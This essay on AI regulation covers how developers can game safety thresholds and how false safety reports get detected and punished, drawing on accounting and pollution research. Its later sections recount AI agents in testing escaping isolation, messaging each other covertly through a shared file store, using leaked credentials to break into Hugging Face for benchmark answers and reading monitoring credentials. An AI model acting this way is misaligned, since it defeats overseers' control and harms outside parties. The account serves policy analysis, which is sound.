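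Evaluators can keep the current questions secret and still publish most of what a reader needs, including the skills the test covers, who wrote and checked it, how it is scored and a few sample questions. Before testing begins, they can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full set, which is a short code computed from the questions. Anyone who later receives the questions can recompute the code to confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results.

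The evaluator can release a set of questions once it is too old to use, so that outsiders can check past scores. This works for mathematics or ordinary programming, but questions about making a pathogen may never be safe to publish. A second body with the right security clearance would have to inspect those questions and report publicly on their quality. The public would have to trust both institutions because it couldn't check the questions itself.

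## Are precise thresholds harder to game than vague ones?

Even a sound test leads to stronger safeguards only if someone decides that the result has crossed a threshold. A developer can argue about what a vague threshold means once the result is in, but it knows exactly what to stay below if the threshold is a number. A dispute over one of OpenAI's coding models illustrates the problem with vague thresholds. The evidence on numerical thresholds comes mostly from company accounts and pollution reports.

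### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High if it automates either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important security flaws. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that the model could do either, but OpenAI could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. In one test, a set of simulated network attacks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

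A High rating in cybersecurity triggers several safeguards. OpenAI did introduce the ones that stop customers from misusing the model. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that the company restricted the riskiest uses to vetted security professionals and delayed full access for developers. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research.

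The framework's table lists each threshold alongside the associated risk and the required safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column, however, describes how a model might get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

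OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use was not good enough for a formal report on these safeguards, because the monitoring reviewed the model's actions but could not block them. OpenAI also wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards for a High model only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

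The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow theirs. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the framework's wording ambiguous. The Midas Project said that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

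The watchdog's reading is more natural, since the column that lists the requirements does not mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some support, because the framework's only explanation of why a model capable of hacking needs misalignment safeguards depends on autonomy. When the framework came out, before any product was at stake, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but signaled doubt by adding "probably".

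OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. It assumed that the model had High cybersecurity ability because it could not rule this out. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but assumed that the model lacked it, relying on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Other evidence was mixed. The system card describes "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours, but the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in one of Irregular's tests.

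### What followed

OpenAI had promised to clarify the wording in a later version of the framework. In May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it named as its official framework under SB 53. The new framework's middle tier for cyberattacks repeats most of the old definition of High but requires no misalignment safeguards. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures instead, and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A watchdog would now find it harder to bring the same complaint under SB 53, because the disputed promise is not in the document OpenAI wrote to comply with the law.

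In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack with their safety filters off. The models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. According to Nolan's later article for Fortune (July 2026), they had worked for days without human direction. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.

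The incident started a second argument about wording. OpenAI promises that if a model reaches its "Critical" threshold, it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if it can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. Johnston thought the models had met the plain meaning of this definition, but conceded that "all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw than those they had used. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the threshold crossed.

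Vague thresholds can still affect what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its model Astra might meet its Critical threshold. It had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It had also extended its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*. But in each case, OpenAI decided for itself when the threshold's wording applied.

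### A number to stay below

A numerical threshold would have prevented some of these arguments. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account from the Midas Project, describes one that xAI adopted in August 2025. The company committed not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. Outsiders could see the conflict, and xAI had to argue that the threshold did not apply to coding models. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a reported rate of 49%, just under the threshold.

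A single score just below the limit does not show that a company gamed the test. On a test of 1,000 independent questions, a score of 49% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the model's true rate could well be above a 50% limit. The score could also reflect real work to make the model less deceptive. To distinguish gaming from chance or real improvement, researchers usually look across many firms for bunching, an unusually large number of results just on the favourable side of a threshold.

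The best-known example comes from company profits. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, divided American companies into narrow bands according to their earnings as a share of their market value. If nobody manipulated earnings, the number of companies should change fairly smoothly from one band to the next. They therefore estimated how many companies to expect in each band from its two neighbours:

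expected number = (number in the band below + number in the band above) ÷ 2

Suppose 300 companies report losses of between 1% and 2% of their market value, 200 report losses of less than 1%, and 480 report profits of less than 1%. The expected number with the smallest losses is the average of the two neighbouring groups, (300 + 480) ÷ 2 = 390, which is 190 more than the actual number. Chance would typically move this figure by about 20, so a shortfall of 190 is very hard to explain as luck.

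Burgstahler and Dichev found that companies reported fewer small losses and more small profits than expected. They estimated that 30–44% of companies heading for a small loss used their discretion over the accounts to report a profit instead. The pattern was similar but weaker around the previous year's earnings, where an estimated 8–12% of companies heading for a small fall reported a rise.

Durtschi and Easton (2005) disputed this in *Earnings Management? The Shapes of the Frequency Distributions of Earnings Metrics Are Not Evidence Ipso Facto*. They argued that dividing earnings by market value could itself produce the gap, because investors value loss-making companies differently from profitable ones. For example, a one-cent loss on a $1 share is 1% of the share's value, but a one-cent profit on a $5 share is only 0.2%. The loss therefore appears further from zero than the profit, even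 if both companies reported honestly. They also pointed out that researchers' sample selection can remove more small losses than small profits.

Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) replied in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* that these effects did not account for the pattern. In the same year, Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson reported in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* that the gap had vanished after the American accounting reforms of 2002. A gap that came only from the arithmetic should have survived the reforms, so manipulation probably explains at least part of it. Still, the argument is a reason not to treat every pile-up as proof of cheating.

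Air pollution readings avoid the problem of dividing by market value. For years, the Chinese government rewarded cities for "blue-sky days", when an official pollution index was 100 or lower. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) examined the daily readings that cities reported between 2001 and 2010. In about half of the cities, the readings for particle pollution had a suspicious break at the cut-off. Suspicious readings were also more common on days when they would be hardest to detect.

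Ghanem and Zhang describe the pile-up of readings just under the limit as suggestive evidence of manipulation. A city could in principle produce the same pattern honestly by closing factories whenever it was about to miss the limit. A second measurement can rule out that explanation, as in Gujarat, where the auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit but the back-checks did not.

AI regulators will rarely have enough data to look for bunching, because only a few companies build frontier models and each sets its own capability thresholds. In the invented example about profits, a sample one-hundredth of the size would contain two companies with the smallest losses instead of an expected four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A regulator that suspects a particular score would learn more by repeating the test.

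### Staying outside the rules

A company can also game a coverage threshold, which determines whether a law applies to it, without reporting anything false. The American accounting reforms of 2002 made listed companies assess their internal controls and have an auditor check the assessment. Regulators repeatedly postponed this duty for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors.

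Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies responded to the exemption by staying small. They invested less than comparison companies, paid more cash to shareholders and had fewer shares held by outsiders. They also published more bad news and reported lower earnings, which would tend to hold down their share value. A poor year could explain any one of these, but together they suggest that some owners were willing to make real sacrifices to avoid the audit.

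A coverage threshold can also make the published record misleading. American plants report their releases of a toxic chemical only if they handle more than a threshold amount of it in a year. For many chemicals that a plant uses but does not make or process, that threshold is 10,000 pounds. Suppose a plant uses 10,100 pounds and releases 2,000 one year, then uses 9,900 and releases 1,960 the next. The plant no longer has to report, so 2,000 pounds disappear from the public record even though its releases fell by only 40.

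*What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimates that up to 40% of the reported decline in toxic releases in Massachusetts could be "phantom reductions", which appear when plants fall below the reporting threshold and stop reporting releases that may continue. Some plants would have fallen below it simply because their business changed, not to avoid reporting, but readers would overestimate the environmental improvement either way.

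### Counting computing power

SB 53's coverage thresholds, 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, are precise, but a developer still has to decide which operations to count.

The statute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material modification. It does not mention several other activities that can improve a model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that developers should count everything they spend on a project, including work on a "teacher" model whose answers help train the new one, and versions they try and abandon. They were not writing about any particular law, but an invented model shows how much the choice could matter under SB 53:

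| Activity | Operations | Narrow count | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 7 × 10^25 | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | Included | Included |
| Training the teacher model | 4 × 10^25 | Left out | Included |
| Abandoned versions | 2 × 10^25 | Left out | Included |
| Total | | 0.9 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

The narrow count puts the model below the threshold, and the full count well above it. Casper and colleagues give the real example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported spending less than $6 million to develop its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, the more powerful model it had used as a teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving out abandoned versions, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole.

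Casper and colleagues would let a developer exclude the computing used to make other people's free models and data, because it often could not find out the amount. But a developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and exclude it as a free model. To prevent this, they suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself had released in, say, the previous six months. A developer could also leave out work that only makes a model safer, so that the threshold does not discourage safety testing, but it would have to give a justification that an auditor could check.

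The 10^26 threshold could miss dangerous models even if every developer counted operations the same way. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, then finds better methods and trains an equally capable one with 0.8 × 10^26. SB 53 would require a model report only for the first.

The developer might train models more cheaply for commercial reasons, without trying to avoid the law. But readers would still see something like Bennear's phantom reductions, because dangerous models would drop out of the mandatory record as they became cheaper to build. Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators revisit such thresholds regularly, perhaps every three or six months, to keep up with the technology.

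Outsiders cannot easily check which models are covered, because the developer holds the records of how much computing it used. Casper and colleagues would require developers to produce an itemised count that an auditor could check, and to explain their estimates and exclusions. A developer that expects its model to fall just below the threshold should have to file the count too. Otherwise the regulator would see counts only for models that developers already accept are covered.

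The revenue threshold is easier to check because auditors already examine company accounts. The leading developers are far above it, and a company that doubles its sales every year would give up a lot of growth to stay below $500 million. The companies that Gao and colleagues studied probably had less growth to lose. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, which is a bigger weakness. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a very capable model without having to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. Governor Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed California's earlier AI safety bill. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

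### Making thresholds harder to game

Using several thresholds makes a law harder to game only if crossing any one of them is enough to trigger it. Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for computing and cost, and a model that crossed either would be covered. A developer that replaced computer-generated training data with human writing would use less computing but spend more money, so it could still be covered. SB 53's heaviest duties, by contrast, apply only to developers that pass both of its thresholds, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either one.

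Capability thresholds can have the same weakness. OpenAI treats a strong result on all three of its cybersecurity tests as necessary, though not sufficient, for a High rating. A developer with a rule like this could keep a model's rating down through weak elicitation on just one test. If a strong result on any one test triggered the safeguards, the developer would need weak elicitation on every test. But that rule would also cause more false alarms, since a model might do well on one narrow test without being able to carry out a real attack.

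Publishing the margin would show readers how close a decision was. OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked the required consistency. The company measures consistency with CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in websites. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. OpenAI also considered other evidence, and the newer model did much better in the simulated network attacks. But a reader who saw only the models' different ratings would imagine a much larger difference in consistency than the scores support.

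A developer should therefore publish the score, the threshold and the margin of error along with its verdict. For a coverage threshold, it could give the total number of operations, rounded if necessary to protect trade secrets. Developers could still aim for 49%, but a regulator could choose the results closest to the threshold for a second test.

With a safety buffer, developers must add safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50%, and the developer must add safeguards at 40%. A developer that makes its model look eight points weaker could report 39% when the true score is 47%, which is still below the dangerous level. Without the buffer, it could report 49% when the true score is 57%. Scores might bunch just under 40% instead of 50%, but the bunching would do less harm. The buffer would also require expensive safeguards for some harmless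 models.

The buffer has to apply to every condition in the rule. OpenAI applied one to cybersecurity by treating an uncertain result as High, but then lost much of the benefit by requiring firmer evidence of autonomy. When reaching a single threshold has large consequences, the people who decide whether a model has reached it also come under pressure. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, has described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. If safeguards increased in several small steps, developers would have less to gain from any one decision.

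None of this settles what an ambiguous sentence means. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends how to apply the framework, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve a dispute over an ambiguous sentence before a model's release. In American accounting, an independent board writes the standards and the SEC oversees it, so a company does not make the final decision about what the standards mean.

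An AI regulator could offer binding answers to questions about a developer's framework. If a developer released a model before getting an answer, the stricter reading would apply. Similarly, courts often read unclear terms in insurance policies against the insurers that wrote them. Under this rule, OpenAI would have needed either to add the misalignment safeguards or to ask about the wording before it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

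The rule could also encourage developers to promise less, since they cannot be held to a strict reading of a safeguard they never mention. The regulator would so need to require a minimum set of thresholds and safeguards in every framework. It should also publish its answers, as the SEC does with its comment letters. A developer could still rewrite an unclear promise, but the new version would apply only to models the developer had not yet tested.

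## What gets false reports caught and punished?

Reading a developer's promises strictly achieves little if nobody finds out when the developer breaks them, or if the penalty is tiny. Researchers have exposed doubtful pollution reports by comparing them with measurements the polluter did not control, and employees have exposed many company frauds. AI laws so far make only limited use of either method, and the largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is less than a day's revenue for any company that has to publish a safety framework.

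### Measurements the firm does not control

American factories report their yearly releases of toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, often using estimates rather than measurements. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's own monitors. Plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops.

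A monitor also picks up chemicals from traffic and from businesses too small to report, so a mismatch does not prove that a plant lied. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore ran a second test, which looks only at the first digit of each number. In many collections of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are the most common. This pattern is known as Benford's law:

share of numbers starting with digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

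In many large sets of measurements, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. People who guess or invent figures rarely reproduce this pattern. If the monitors' readings for a chemical follow it, the plants' reports should too, but the reports for lead and nitric acid did not. Checking for this pattern cannot distinguish a careless estimate from a dishonest one. It also requires many figures, so it would reveal little about a single report on an AI model.

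The EPA also uses simpler checks. According to its *TRI Data Quality*, staff look for plants that keep large quantities of volatile chemicals but report small releases to the air, plants that report the same quantities for more than two years, and plants that gave significantly different figures to other EPA programs. AI regulators could easily copy the last check. A developer that has signed the EU Code sends EU regulators a detailed report on a model and publishes a summary about the same model in California, and the two should agree. Officials would need permission to compare them, because much of the EU report is confidential.

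Chinese power plants have automatic monitors in their chimneys. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compares the monitors' readings with satellite images after stricter limits on sulfur dioxide took effect in July 2014. The concentrations the monitors reported fell by 13.9%, while the satellite measure fell by about half as much on average.

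The plants could have reported honestly and still produced that difference. Suppose a power plant emits half of the sulfur dioxide in the air above it, and other factories and homes emit the rest. If the plant cuts its emissions by 14%, the satellite will record a fall of only 7%. The differences between regions are more suspicious. Karplus and colleagues found that the two measures matched less well where the limits had tightened most, which is where plants had the strongest reason to understate their emissions. Satellite data can't identify which plant misreported, but they can help inspectors decide where to look, even where audits have found nothing wrong, as MIT's *Checking China's pollution by satellite* points out.

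Chinese cities provide clearer evidence, because the central government took the reporting away from the officials it was judging. Local officials had long handled the readings that decided how many "blue-sky days" their city could claim. The central government then moved cities to automatic monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported particle concentrations rose by 35% as soon as a city's monitoring became automatic, and stayed higher. Because cities switched on different dates, weather or economic growth is unlikely to explain the rise. Dishonesty may not account for all of it, though, since new equipment can read higher than old equipment for technical reasons.

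People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch. This suggests that the earlier figures had led some residents to protect themselves too little.

### What could check an AI developer's report

Unannounced tests through ordinary customer accounts are the closest equivalent to satellite monitoring for checking whether a model could help build a weapon, but they cannot reach models that a company uses only internally. Incidents can reveal problems with those models, particularly when someone outside the company keeps a separate record of what happened.

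The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best example so far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training runs that began in May. OpenAI was running many agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. The agents found that they could send each other messages by leaving files in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. By 26 May one of them had also found a way to reach the internet.

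On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and the company resumed its tests. The agents had a new board running by 8 July. Many were stuck on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. The agents began to look for the answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

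Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to the message board but decided they did not need to stop the test. An internal team had seen an agent using the board a month earlier. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance.

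The company could reconstruct all this because it had saved the agents' actions and written reasoning. Such logs are the closest equivalent to a monitor in a chimney, and they have a similar weakness because the developer controls them. The agents may also be able to interfere with them. Axios reports that the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. To rely on logs, a regulator would need developers to send copies in real time to a system that neither the research staff nor the models can alter.

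An outside investigation can also leave gaps if the developer sets its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the main attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the warning signs in May and June, and most of the week in which agents took over part of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI covered those events in its own report, but readers have no independent account of them from METR and Redwood.

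California's incident reporting rule did not fill the gap. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. A developer could therefore comply fully with the rule while its models break into another company. Ziosi and colleagues list better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure, and OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

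### What insiders know

A developer that withholds an alarming test result, or deliberately runs a weak test, usually leaves no evidence outside the company. Its employees may be the only people who know.

Employees have exposed many financial frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The table shows how often some of the main groups exposed a fraud.

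| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Employees exposed more frauds than the auditors or the SEC, although looking for fraud was not their job. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, forced out or given a different role for exposing the fraud.

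Money seems to persuade more employees to take that risk. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim part of the money it recovers. These rewards are especially relevant in health care, where the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards had encouraged baseless suits.

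Their sample includes only exposed frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the same three economists, uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many stay hidden. After the Enron scandal destroyed Andersen, its former clients had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists examined these companies' accounts much more closely. A fraud that had already begun at one of them was therefore more likely to be exposed than a similar fraud elsewhere.

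Suppose investigators expose frauds at 6% of Andersen's former clients and at 2% of other companies over the same period. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra attention caught every fraud among the former clients, the normal detection rate is:

2% ÷ 6% = one-third

Dyck and colleagues' estimate from the real data is also one-third. The normal detection rate would be lower if even the extra attention missed some frauds. If it caught only 80%, for example, the normal rate would be about 27%. The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, an assumption Dyck and colleagues support with comparisons from before the collapse. They conclude that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an error range of 7% to 14%.

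Something similar may have happened in AI after the Hugging Face attack. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Three companies are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but these disclosures suggest that outsiders had heard about only some of the incidents.

### Whistleblower rules for AI

SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a violation of the law, or about company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and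 give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Winshell's earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), reported that legislators had given up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

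The narrow definition matters because people outside the safety team can see important evidence. An engineer who schedules computing jobs may know that the company ran a test 12 times and published one result. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, so the engineer could probably report a false statement safely. But if the published result is accurate, the company may not have broken any law, and the engineer would then have much weaker protection for reporting the strategic compliance.

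The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, protecting contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, whether or not those workers can show that the company broke a rule.

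SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC pays them 10–30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. If SB 53 paid the SEC's top rate, a whistleblower would receive $300,000 from the maximum fine for one violation. That may be too little to persuade a specialist to report if they expect never to work at a leading AI company again.

### When a fine is worth risking

A company that weighs up whether to mislead the public has to consider both how likely it is to be caught and what happens then:

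expected penalty = chance of being caught × size of the penalty

A developer just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine of $1 million equals less than 18 hours of its revenue. Suppose the developer gains $5 million by releasing a model on time instead of investigating a worrying result. The table shows what it would expect to pay for one violation and the fine needed to cancel out the gain.

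| Chance of being caught | Expected penalty with a $1 million fine | Fine that would cancel out a $5 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $50 million |
| One-third | $333,000 | $15 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $5 million |

Even if the state caught every violation, this developer would still come out $4 million ahead. The Attorney General could allege several violations at once, for example over a framework, a model report and a missed incident report, but removing the gain would take at least five maximum fines. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so its maximum grows with the company.

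Catching more violations helps as much as raising the fine. If the state raised the chance of detection from 10% to 30%, the expected penalty would triple without any new law. In 2025 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). These staff could at least tell whether a developer's answer to a subpoena is complete.

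### Lost reputation and personal risk

Fines are only part of what a company loses when it is caught. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for misstating their finances. Fines and other legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The researchers estimated that damage to a company's reputation cost more than 7.5 times as much, because customers bought less and lenders and suppliers demanded better terms.

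"The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books" estimates lost reputation by taking the total fall in a company's market value when the news came out, then subtracting the amount by which that value had been inflated and the expected legal penalties. A company that had inflated its value by $100 million typically lost that $100 million, another $36 million in legal penalties and about $271 million in reputation. The reputation figure would be too large if other bad news emerged at the same time, but the error would have to be very large for the true loss to be as small as the legal penalties.

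In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that companies caught breaking environmental laws lost about as much market value as their legal penalties cost them, so they apparently lost little or nothing in reputation. False accounts damage a company's reputation more, probably because they hurt its investors and customers, while pollution mostly harms people who do no business with it.

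False AI safety reports could fall into either group. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files has good reason to care whether the developer described the agent's behavior honestly. It may care much less if the developer hid a result on biological weapons, because the harm would fall mostly on strangers. For such risks, regulators probably cannot rely on the market to add much to the fine.

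Fining a company may also have little effect on the executive who approved the report. In 2002, Congress made the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies personally certify their accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for anyone who willfully certifies a false report. Research on whether the signatures themselves helped is mixed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007) that investors hardly reacted when large companies certified their accounts. Hirtle found in a 2006 study that banks' share prices rose when their chief executives signed, perhaps because a bank's accounts are especially hard for outsiders to judge.

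Both studies measured whether investors learned anything from the signature, but they did not show whether executives checked the accounts more carefully before signing. After 2002, American companies no longer reported suspiciously few small losses, but Congress introduced new audit rules and inspections at the same time, so the change cannot be attributed to certification alone.

Executives also faced personal consequences without a signature. In a second 2008 paper, *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin tracked 2,206 people whom American authorities had held responsible for false accounts since 1978. By the end of the enforcement process, 93% had lost their jobs.

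Certification could still be useful in AI because it can turn an omission into a false statement. SB 53 does not require an executive to sign a model report. If the head of testing had to certify that the report listed every relevant test, leaving out a bad result would be a lie for which a named person was responsible, rather than strategic compliance.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. None of the claims has been proved. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Xinhua reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) that, according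 to the filing, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

The claim closest to strategic compliance is Bonta's allegation that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that the company actually broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents carried out other attacks, including on databases of software code and on foreign government databases that held health information.

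The suit also alleges that OpenAI withheld information. California Attorney General Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered with little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 of these incidents public. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this part of the suit as an accusation that the company obstructed the investigation.

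The gap between 80 and 27 does not by itself show concealment, though it looks bad. Some incidents may have been minor, or OpenAI may have discovered them only after it published its count. A court would need to know how OpenAI defined an incident each time and when it learned of each one.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He called OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face hack "extensive and transparent", and pointed to its technical report, the independent analysis and its stronger safeguards. The company also said it had cooperated constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

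OpenAI's claim of transparency has some support, since it published many of the warning signs itself and admitted that some could have led it to act sooner. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI credits its own monitoring alert on 19 July and says it contacted Hugging Face after making the connection.

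The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It does not list SB 53 as a ground, but a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so SB 53 could still play a part in the argument. Forlini reported that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI in September of violating SB 53, but that accusation concerned missing risk assessments rather than the attack.

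California's older Unfair Competition Law may be easier to use against a misleading safety statement than SB 53. SB 53's ban on such statements covers only certain subjects and has a good-faith exemption. Under the Unfair Competition Law, courts generally ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

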